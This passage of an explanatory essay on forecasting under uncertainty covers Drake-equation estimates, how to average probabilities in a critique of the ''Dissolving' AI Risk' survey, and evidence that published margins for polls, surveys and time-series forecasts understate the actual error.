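The published 52% and 38% have been hard to reproduce. Fodor's rebuild gave 47% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe, and Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, got 48% and 26%. Lumina checked the original code but did not find the reason. The most likely explanation is a difference in units. Lumina's formula applies the spread of 50 to natural logarithms, which makes it only about 22 orders of magnitude. A spread of 22 orders of magnitude gives roughly the rebuilt models' figures,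 while a spread of 50 gives roughly the published ones.

In the table, only this spread changes, while the other six ranges and the median of one start per planet stay fixed.

| Standard deviation of the rate at which life starts | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 orders of magnitude | 52% | 39% |
| 22 orders of magnitude | 48% | 27% |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 31% | 1% |
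| None, with life on every habitable planet | 10% | 0% |

The chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls slowly as the spread shrinks. It is still 10% even if life begins on every habitable planet, so an empty galaxy would be unremarkable. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe depends entirely on the spread. The lowest values of the other six factors multiply to 0.00001, so N can't fall below 10⁻¹⁰ unless the origin-of-life factor is also very small.

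The spread is a premise about an unmeasured factor, and other researchers have chosen very different spreads. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, proposed that the distribution for the chance of intelligence evolving at a suitable site should run from 1 down to 10 to the power of −10¹²². This distribution favours our being isolated, but Lacki warns against confidence in that conclusion. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, assumed a log-uniform distribution for the ratio between the rates at which civilisations appear and disappear. Under that assumption, the galaxy tends to be either almost empty or almost full, as in the model with the 50 orders of magnitude.

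### What Earth's early life can tell us

Fodor's assumption that life begins on at least 1% of habitable planets relies on a 2002 calculation by the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis. Because life appeared soon after Earth formed, they concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of life starting on a similar planet is above 13%.

They began with a uniform *prior*, a distribution that represents belief before seeing the evidence and, in this case, treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, points out that this prior is far from neutral, because it nearly rules out extreme values. It gives 95% confidence that the chance is above 5% before any fossil evidence is considered, so the evidence only raised that lower limit from 5% to 13%.

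Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tried several priors and found that the choice of prior dominated their estimate of how readily life arises. Evolution took almost 4 billion years to produce observers on Earth. If it usually takes that long, observers will find that life began early on their own planet even if life is very rare. And if life is so improbable that it starts only once, it could start at any point in the available time, whether its chance was one in a thousand or one in 10¹⁰⁰, so an early date can't be used to distinguish those two chances.

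Results from a prior that counts orders of magnitude can depend strongly on where the analyst cuts off the range, as Kipping (2020) found for the usual family of priors in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*. He developed a method that avoids this choice. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), he applied it to newer evidence that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago, and got odds of 13 to 1 that life starts quickly in Earth-like conditions.

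The 2018 model gives equal probability to rates above and below one start per planet. Applying those odds of 13 to 1 would lower the chance that the rate is below one from 50% to 7%, and the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to about 16%. This adjustment is rough because Kipping's categories of fast and slow don't exactly match a split at one start per planet. He also notes that Earth-like conditions may be rare, in which case some of the doubt would move into the factor for habitable planets.

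### Does our own existence count?

Baak and Snoek argue that Sandberg and colleagues overlooked the evidence of our own existence. The Drake equation counts our civilisation too, so a model has a problem if it makes even one civilisation in the observable universe extremely improbable. They excluded expected numbers below 0.051 for the observable universe from their rebuilt model, because those values give less than a 5% chance that even one civilisation exists. The chance that the expected number is below 1 fell from 48% to 32% for the galaxy, and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe.

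Many astronomers and philosophers reject the first step. They say we could only find ourselves on a planet where life had begun, so our existence isn't evidence of how often it begins. Baak and Snoek compare this to refusing to count a run of heads as evidence about a coin because the run has already happened, though they accept that the point is controversial.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, take a position between these two. They argue that our existence counts only against values so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. They think pessimistic estimates of how common life is remain viable despite both our existence and life's early start on Earth. Their lower limit depends on the number of suitable planets in the whole universe, so it could be far below Baak and Snoek's if the universe extends far beyond the part we can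 observe.

### Silence without the extreme spread

Spahn and Teufl explain why we have detected no alien signals without assuming a spread of hundreds of orders of magnitude. Their model simulates planets that move between four stages, from no life to a space age, and sometimes fall back. They use it to estimate the chance that a signal from within 500 light-years has reached Earth in the roughly 65 years we have been able to receive one. The average time before life appears varies from 1 million to 10 billion years, a range of only four orders of magnitude.

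Spahn and Teufl ran 100,000 random combinations of inputs for each of several assumptions about how common habitable planets are. When they assumed that 60% of stars have one, the median chance of contact was below 42%. For histories like Earth's, it was below 6%. They call their input ranges "certainly arbitrary" and describe the 500-light-year signal range as generous. If alien signals were as weak as Earth's, the range would be under 10 light-years and the chance of contact below 0.1%. The model covers only signals, so it doesn't explain why nobody has settled the galaxy.

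Finding life elsewhere would do more to settle the question than another set of ranges. Lumina calculated that if microbes were found on Saturn's moon Titan, the versions of the model that gave a 48% and an 84% chance that we are alone in the galaxy would both give 6.6%. Lumina takes this as a sign that the original ranges are too extreme, because they assume that life begins either almost everywhere or almost nowhere, and one discovery would rule out the second. Spiegel and Turner, who used a simpler model, also concluded that finding a single independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence than the date life began on Earth.

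## Does uncertainty about the inputs change the probability of a single event?

Often it doesn't. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin once. The chance of heads on that toss is either 99% or 1%, but anyone who doesn't know which coin was chosen should put it at 50%, the average of the two and the same probability as for a fair coin.

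Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, uses "definitive number" for the number you would assign as an event's probability if you knew that number. Here it is 99% or 1%. He shows that logical consistency requires the probability of a single event to be the mean of the definitive number's distribution, rather than the median, which people sometimes suggest. Any decision made without further information must also use the mean.

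The same holds when an event depends on several steps. Suppose an accident happens only if two safeguards fail, and each safeguard's chance of failing is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The average is 25%, or 50% × 50%. That is the right figure for a bet, even though the chance is 9% or less in three of the four cases. It would still be 25% if engineers narrowed each safeguard's chance of failing to between 49% and 51%.

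If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the probability that all of them happen is the product of their average probabilities, however wide the ranges are. The average number of civilisations in the Drake calculation followed the same rule, but the chance of an empty galaxy didn't, because it isn't proportional to the number of civilisations.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a six-step model of catastrophe from AI. He multiplied the chance that people could build advanced, goal-directed AI systems by 2070 by the chances of five further steps, ending with humanity's permanent loss of power. The product was about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

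The 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied the method that Sandberg and colleagues had used on published Drake estimates to a modified version of this model. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk at 15% and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its plans. The contest question assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, exists, so the essay dropped Carlsmith's first step. It also added a step to exclude deliberate misuse.

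The essayist then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Each probability is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
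| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until AGI permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

To include the uncertainty, the essayist drew an answer from a random respondent for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Over 5,000 repetitions, more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%.

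That 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To combine n probabilities, you multiply their odds, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability. For probabilities of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, and the combined probability is 3.2%. The ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

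The essayist argued that low answers and high answers do not cancel out in a chain. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a further answer of 100% would not change the product. This explains well why a typical product is small. But occasional runs of high answers give products large enough to offset many small ones in the arithmetic mean, which was 9.65% for the same 5,000 simulations.

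A reader commenting on the essay asked what would happen if the essayist took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each of the six steps and multiplied the means. The result was 9.74%, almost identical to the simulation's average risk, as expected when the simulation mixes the answers independently. The spread of the answers therefore had no effect on the average risk.

So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which the essayist attributed to accounting for uncertainty, comes from the averaging rule. The step averages in the table are also geometric means of odds. At each step, the rule gives a lot of weight to answers close to 100%, which raises the averages and their product. After the mixing, most products are small, and the rule gives a lot of weight to those closest to zero, which lowers their average.

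Another reader pointed out that 7.6% of the simulations had a risk above 35%. If those simulations represent worlds we might be living in, they contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%.

### Optimists and pessimists

Mixing different people's answers also assumes that someone who gives a low answer at one step is no more likely than others to give one at the next. The essayist checked the correlations and thought them too weak to change the conclusion. But three of the 42 respondents gave answers below 10% at three or more steps. If the low answers had been scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one such person.

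A reader proposed a simple test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the mixed ones. The arithmetic mean of the respondents' own products was 17.3%, against 9.65% for the mixed answers. (Some of the gap may be due to missing answers, which the two calculations treat differently.)

The gap is what we would expect if the answers are positively correlated. For two uncertain probabilities X and Y, the mean of the product is

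mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The *covariance* measures how much X and Y tend to be high or low together, and it is zero if they are independent. A positive covariance raises the chance that both steps happen, and a negative one lowers it.

In one reader's example, an optimist gives 10% at each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Multiplying their six estimates gives a chance of catastrophe of one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist. If we think one of them is right about every step but have no idea which, the chance is 47%. If each is equally likely to be right about any given step, independently of the other steps, the average at each step is 54.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 2.6%.

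The table compares the survey with this example. We calculated the figures in the last column, except the 47% and 0.4%, which the reader gave.

| Method | 42 respondents | Optimist and pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each person's answers together, arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 47% |
| Keep each person's answers together, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Mix the answers, arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 2.6% |
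| Mix the answers, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 21% |

Multiplying step by step also gives 47%, provided we update our estimate after each step. We start by giving the first step 54.5%. If it happens, that is strong evidence for the pessimist, whose share of our credence rises from 50% to 91%. We should then give the second step 91% as well and, if that happens too, the third step 98%. Using 54.5% for every step would ignore the evidence from the earlier steps.

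*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger for a similar mistake, which it calls the multi-stage fallacy. The blogger split the argument for AI catastrophe into five stages and multiplied their probabilities. Even small errors of this kind add up over several stages. The survey may have the same problem. When the essayist asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2% (using the geometric mean of odds), but the products of their estimates for each step averaged only 2.3% by the same method.

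We can't tell from that gap which figure to trust. The products may be too low because respondents didn't fully imagine that the earlier steps had happened, or the direct answers may be too high because respondents never noticed how improbable their own views made the whole chain. The essayist favoured the second explanation.

A forecaster faces a similar choice about the correlation between answers. She might want to remove it if it comes from general optimism or pessimism, but she should keep it if it comes from the subject itself. For example, a more powerful AI might be both more tempting to deploy and harder to stop. The 9.65% is right only if the uncertainties about the six steps are independent, and nobody in the discussion made a strong case that they are.

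### Which average should a forecaster use?

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The arithmetic mean gives each a third. You could scale the three figures to add up to 100%, but then the probability of one outcome would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

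According to the essay, the arithmetic mean of experts' probabilities is also clearly correct when one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and you can't tell which expert is which. The two-coin example has the same form, with coins in place of experts.

The choice between the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds can change a decision. A reader of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* imagined a bet that pays $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean, 25%, gives an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9% and an expected loss of about $11. Someone who took many such bets, with a newly chosen coin each time, would make about $5 per bet.

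On the other hand, the arithmetic mean barely changes when a very low estimate gets even lower. Suppose one expert says 10%, and another, who has inside information, says either 0.1% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases. The geometric mean of odds is 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, so it reflects the insider's information. A reader replying to the essay on averaging gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent buy.

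Supporters of the geometric mean also point out that if all the experts agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence favors an outcome, combining their probabilities and then updating by Bayes' rule gives the same result as updating first and then combining. The arithmetic mean with fixed weights doesn't have this property. But it isn't obvious that fixed weights are desirable, because new evidence can also show which expert was right, as it did with the optimist and the pessimist.

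The geometric mean has done well in practice. Someone who replied to the essay on averaging had tested several rules on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. He used the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. When recent forecasts got more weight, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116 and the arithmetic mean 0.122. Without the weighting, they scored 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of average. The geometric mean may have done better partly because it tends to give more extreme answers, which helps if forecasters are too cautious.

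Neither average is right when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. The essay on averaging gives the example of a claim that starts at 50%. Two experts each find independent evidence against it and lower their estimates to 25%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, so together they move the odds from 1:1 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. If the claim had started at 10% and each expert had found independent evidence that raised it to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. Either average would give 25% in both cases.

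The two rules mostly suit different problems. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine several people's considered opinions about one event, especially if their track records support it. The arithmetic mean is correct for a set of possible worlds, each with a stated probability and a stated risk, because in that case it follows from the rules of probability. The essayist described the 5,000 products as possible worlds but then took their geometric mean of odds. If they are possible worlds, the arithmetic mean applies, and the mixed data give about 9.7%, which is lower than the Future Fund's 15% but well above 3%.

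The essayist only weakly preferred the geometric mean and said any single average was a poor substitute for the whole distribution. One reader's data check supports this concern. When the essayist dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Where the spread does matter

The spread matters when there is more than one event. If the chosen coin from the first example is tossed twice, the chance of two heads is 49%, compared with 25% for an ordinary coin. In 100 tosses, the chosen coin will land heads about 99 times or about once, and almost never 50 times, although 50 is the average.

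Howard's example is nuclear power, where the failure of one plant can make the failure of another much more probable. Suppose a country has 100 plants of the same design. Each plant has a 0.01% chance of a serious failure if the design is sound and a 5% chance if it is flawed, and there is a 10% chance that it is flawed. Any particular plant then has a 0.51% chance of failing. But if one fails, the design is almost certainly flawed, and the chance that another plant fails rises to 4.9%.

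The shared flaw also lowers the chance of at least one failure. The expected number of failures is about 0.5 either way. If each plant independently had a 0.51% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 40%. With the shared flaw it is 11%, because the failures are concentrated in the unlikely case where the design is bad. The same effect made an empty galaxy much more probable in the Drake calculation.

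Uncertainty about the inputs could matter for AI too. The essayist acknowledged that the six-step model assumes only one AGI is ever invented. If there were ten, and some fact common to all of them made it equally likely that each had a 1% or a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 49%. It would be 65% if each had an independent 10% chance.

Spread also makes it worth finding out which world we are in. The essayist compared this to buying a house in an area where houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire and the rest have a 1% chance. Suppose the average risk is 10%, a fire would cost €300,000, and rewiring would remove the risk for €20,000. Without knowing who did the wiring, the buyer should rewire, since the expected loss from a fire is €30,000. If she could find out, she would rewire only if it was the bad electrician,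 and her expected cost would fall to about €6,100. She should therefore be willing to pay up to about €13,900 for the information. It would have no value if every house had the same 10% risk.

On this basis, the essayist recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. The recommendation depends on how much the risk varies between possible worlds, not on whether the average is 1.6% or 9.7%, but the survey measured how much estimates varied between people. One reader imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. One believes the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which nobody can predict. The other thinks making AI safe is either easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Research into how hard it is would be useless if the first is right and extremely valuable if the second is, but both give the same answer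 to the survey. Some actual respondents told the essayist that their views had two peaks like this, but *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used a form that accepted only one number per step.

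## How much error do published margins leave out?

Unlike the people who answered that survey, many forecasters state a margin, which researchers can check once the outcome is known. In most of the cases they have checked, the outcome fell outside the margin more often than the forecaster said it would. The size of the difference depends on what the margin left out.

### Forecasts from past data

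*Exponential smoothing* is a common way to forecast a series such as monthly sales. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002) matched each version of the method to a statistical model, which made prediction intervals easy to calculate, and tested the models on data from two forecasting competitions. In a later post on the blog Hyndsight, *Prediction intervals too narrow*, Hyndman reported that the 95% intervals contained between 71% and 87% of the values not used to fit the models, depending on the case.

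If forecast errors follow the bell curve, an interval that contains 87% of outcomes needs to be about 1.3 times as wide to contain 95%, and one that contains 71% needs to be almost 1.9 times as wide.

Suppose a shop forecasts next December's sales from ten years of monthly figures. The forecast could be wrong because sales vary randomly from month to month, because the shop misestimated the trend or picked the wrong kind of model, or because next year doesn't follow the pattern of the last ten. Hyndman says that prediction intervals generally account only for the random variation.

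Leaving out uncertainty about the choice of model seems to matter more than leaving out uncertainty about the estimated trend. Chatfield says that the effect of estimating parameters shrinks as the series gets longer and is mainly a concern with fewer than about 50 observations. A simulation in R-bloggers' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren’t as good as we’d hope* also suggests this. The analyst generated many artificial series, fitted a model to 90 observations from each and forecast the next 10. When the software was given the right structure, its 80% and 95% intervals contained the actual values almost as often as they should. They contained them less often when the software chose the structure from the data.

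Chatfield explains why choosing a model leaves so much error out of the published margin. Analysts try many models, keep the one that fits best, and then calculate the margin as if they had known from the start that it was the right one. Part of the good fit is luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. When Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a standard set of airline data, the typical error on new data was about twice the error on the data used for fitting. The ratio was even larger for the more complicated networks, although they fitted the original data better.

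Intervals can also be too narrow because of a few extreme values, or because the forecast depends on another forecast, as when an ice-cream seller has to predict the weather first. Conditions can change too, as they did for many economic series after the 1973 oil crisis.

The statistician David Draper assessed ten economic models that predicted the 1990 price of oil from data up to 1980. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Analysts usually count only the uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, but Draper attributed just 20% or so of the overall variance to it. If that figure is right, an interval that included all the variance would have been more than twice as wide as the usual one.

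### Election polls

Polls can be checked against election results, so researchers have been able to study their errors in detail. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The paper measured the error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote and used the square root of the average squared error as the typical size.

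| Election | Typical error | Expected from random sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average error shared by polls of the same race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President, by state | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

Across all the elections, the polls favoured neither party, but polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction. To check whether the polls were just noisier than random samples, the researchers simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual variance. The real polls' averages were still much further from the election results than the simulated averages were.

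Different polling firms make similar errors because their methods are alike. They have trouble reaching the same groups of people, and they correct for missing answers and decide who is likely to vote in similar ways. If unusually many young people turn out, every firm that expected fewer will be wrong in the same direction. Most firms also calculate their margins as if they had a simple random sample, ignoring the weights they use to make it resemble the population. For some leading polls, allowing for the weights would increase the standard error by about 30%.

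Averaging polls can't remove an error they all share. If each poll has its own error of typically 3 points, and all polls of the race share another of typically 2 points, a single poll will typically be off by about 3.6 points and an average of a hundred polls by just over 2.

Errors in different races in the same state also tend to occur together, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50 depending on the offices. Before the 2016 election, the New York Times gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but he did so in many states at once and won nearly all the important ones.

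Some of this measured error may come from opinion changing after the poll. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues thought this played little part, because polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as polls taken a week before. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, used a model in which preferences drift from day to day and end at the election result. They estimated that the shared error was about 10% smaller in presidential elections and 25% smaller in Senate elections than the earlier method implied, and that the extra scatter among polls was also much smaller. This adjustment is fairer to pollsters, who measure opinion on the day they ask, but it doesn't help someone forecasting the result from the poll, since a late swing makes the forecast wrong anyway.

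Nearly every poll includes undecided voters, whose final choices are unmeasured. Firms usually split them evenly or in proportion to the candidates' support, and the margin of error leaves out any uncertainty about that split. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, found that 5.1% of voters were still undecided in the last week before the 2016 election, compared with 2.7% to 3.9% in the previous three elections. If that 5.1% split two to one in favor of one candidate, the gap between the candidates moves by 1.7 points compared with an even split. Bon and colleagues estimated that undecided voters accounted for a sizeable part of the increase in polling bias in 2016.

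The Shirani-Mehr result doesn't justify doubling every published margin. A reader of the statistics blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) argued that bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, so the right multiplier can't be the same for all surveys. A small, careful survey may need less than doubling and a huge, careless one far more. Andrew Gelman, one of the 2018 paper's four authors, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary but a poor general rule.

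### Polls since 2024

The gap between published margins and actual error has varied from one election to the next since that study. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association, covers 611 polls from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign. It measures the error in one party's lead over the other, which is twice the error in one party's share. The average error was 3.3 points, compared with 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016.

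Sampling error alone would make a random sample of 800 people miss the gap by about 2.8 points on average, which is not far below 3.3. But random errors fall on both sides and cancel, whereas the 2024 polls overstated the Democrats' position by 2.7 points on average, after overstating it by 4.6 in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016. The task force blamed part of the 2024 error on turnout, which rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in counties that had backed Biden. Most pollsters had assumed an electorate much like the previous one.

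In the November 2026 midterm elections, the error went the other way. The polls pointed to a Democratic wave but understated its size, and they missed by more than in 2016 (Rothschild, 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*). In the last three weeks, polls of the national House vote had the Democrats about 9 points ahead, and by mid-November the party was on track to win by about 14. A forecaster who had corrected the 9 points for the 2024 bias would have predicted a lead of about 6 and done worse than one who made no correction.

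Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames most of this miss on turnout as well. He considered whether Democrats had been less willing to answer, but found that most high-quality samples looked politically representative of the public. He attributes the mistakes to the models used to predict which respondents would vote. This is an early reading, and his own final poll also missed, putting the Democrats 12 points ahead. If he is right, interviewing more people wouldn't have helped.

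In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) compared the final polls of five organisations in six Senate races that a leading forecaster had rated toss-ups. Average errors on the gap between the candidates ran from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, though the ranking is rough because some firms polled only four of the races. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats, who won all six seats. If the races had been independent coin tosses, the Democrats would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning them all. Polling errors shared across races make such a sweep much more likely.

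Averaging polls did not prevent large errors in the 2026 midterms. Stevenson (2026), *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final polling averages with early counts. Some averages were off by more than nine points, and the averages had the wrong candidate ahead in the race for governor of Texas and a Senate race in South Carolina.

### Very large surveys

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination with official counts of doses. One recruited active Facebook users, the Census Bureau ran another by email and text message, and the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos ran the third with a panel recruited by post. The Indian survey of 25,000 in the table was the international version of the Facebook survey. *Exploring the Big Data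 Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares it with a smaller Indian survey, CVoter. We calculated the margins from the sample sizes, using the formula for a simple random sample.

| Survey of vaccination in 2021 | People answering each time | Margin of error from sample size alone | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Facebook | 250,000 | 0.2 points | 17 points by mid-May |
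| US, Census Bureau | 75,000 | 0.4 points | 14 points by mid-May |
| US, Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.2 points by mid-May |
| India, Facebook | 25,000 | 0.6 points | 37 points on average, May to September |
| India, CVoter | 2,700 | 1.9 points | 14 points on average, May to September |

The smallest American survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Census Bureau's intervals missed it almost every time, and the Facebook survey's were so narrow that they had practically no chance of containing it.

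An error of this size can arise just from a difference in who answers. If half of all adults have had the vaccine and they are twice as likely as the rest to answer the survey, two thirds of the answers will come from vaccinated people. The survey's estimate of the vaccination rate will then be about 67%, whether 1,000 people answer or 250,000.

Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error:

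error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the number of people in the population, n is the number who answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, which is 0.5 when half the population is vaccinated. The *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between whether someone answered and whether they are vaccinated. It is zero if vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally likely to answer. The United States has roughly 255 million adults, so with 250,000 answers the square root is about 32. A 17-point error then requires a ρ of only about 0.01. In a random sample, ρ would typically be about 0.00006.

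The researchers also found that by April 2021 the Facebook survey was as inaccurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. As a check, a random sample of nine people has a standard error of about 17 points when the true share is half.

Part of the error came from who answered the Facebook survey. Its weights did not adjust for education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues say the mix of respondents can't explain the whole error, so vaccinated people were probably also more likely to answer than unvaccinated people with the same education and background.

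The reply *Big data, big problems* (2021) defends the Facebook survey while accepting that it overestimated vaccination and that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. It argues that people use such surveys to compare places and follow trends, and that for these purposes the survey was as informative as thousands or tens of thousands of random responses a week. The evidence for this is mixed. In March 2021, the survey's ranking of the states by vaccination rate matched the official one only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 would mean identical rankings). By May, the correlation had risen to 0.78.

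The survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because its bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. A constant bias would not have had this effect because, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out, it cancels out when someone compares two polls to see who is gaining.

A much larger collection of German surveys had the same problem. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) compared the vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59 in 34 academic surveys with the official rate. The official rate fell outside the survey's interval in 29 of them, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points. Among people aged 60 and over, it fell outside the interval in 37 of 50 surveys. Early surveys mostly gave figures that were too low and later ones figures that were too high, so no single correction would have fixed them all. In the younger group, the most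 accurate surveys drew people at random and combined two ways of answering, such as online and by telephone. Their typical error was 4 points.

### Analysts and experts

Two analysts can reach different answers from the same data because they clean it differently or choose different models. A margin calculated from one analysis doesn't include this variation. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, measured the variation by giving 164 research teams the same financial data and hypotheses to test. Sampling error couldn't explain any difference between the teams' results, since they all had the same sample.

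The differences were sizeable. They were smaller among teams whose work was easier to reproduce or rated higher by reviewers, and they shrank when teams revised their work after feedback. This suggests that some of the variation came from mistakes or weak methods, and some from choices on which competent people disagree. The teams also underestimated how much their results would vary. A reader of a single paper sees only one of the 164 answers, with a standard error that doesn't include the variation between teams.

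Experts who state a range directly, without a model, also tend to make it too narrow. Chatfield says analysts are generally overconfident about their own judgement, and he quotes a 1996 review that found the evidence on the accuracy of such ranges "not very encouraging". Experienced weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, are an exception.

### When sampling error is the larger part

In some forecasts, most of the uncertainty does come from limited data. Gauthier, Péron and colleagues, in *Partitioning prediction uncertainty in climate-dependent population models*, forecast the population of greater snow geese, which breed in the Arctic, over 40 years. They split the uncertainty between the climate scenarios, the form of the population model, random variation from year to year and sampling error in estimated parameters such as survival and breeding rates. Sampling error soon dominated,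 while uncertainty about the climate scenarios contributed less than 3% of the variance.

A small error in a growth rate adds up because it pushes the forecast the same way every year, while good and bad years partly cancel. Suppose the estimated rate is typically wrong by 1 percentage point, and chance events typically move the population by 5 points a year in either direction. After 4 years, the wrong rate contributes an error of about 4 points and chance contributes about 10. After 40 years, the wrong rate contributes about 40 and chance about 32. More years of observing geese would narrow this forecast, whereas more interviews did little to narrow the coffee filter forecast.

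This is weaker evidence than the studies of polls and vaccination, because nobody has compared the forecast with the number of geese after 40 years. The shares describe only uncertainty inside the model, so they would leave out the effect of a new disease or a change in farming that altered the population.

### Forecasts with no outcome to check

Outside simulations, researchers could measure these gaps only because they had something to compare the forecasts with. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that this is usually impossible, since people run surveys to learn what nobody knows. Even the official figures aren't perfect, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their calculations assuming that the American vaccination counts were wrong by up to 10%.

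Even when the truth is unknown, disagreement between estimates can be a sign of error. The Facebook and Census Bureau surveys used nearly identical questions, but their estimates of the share of people willing to be vaccinated differed by an average of 8.5 points across the states. The samples were too large for chance to explain that gap, so at least one survey had to be badly wrong. Agreement is less informative, since the 2024 polls were unusually close to each other and still leaned towards the Democrats on average.

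A forecaster also cannot borrow a correction factor from the cases that researchers have checked. The real error in presidential polls was about a quarter larger than random sampling would produce, while in the Facebook survey it was more than a hundred times larger. A reader cannot tell from the sample size or the stated margin which of these a new forecast resembles.

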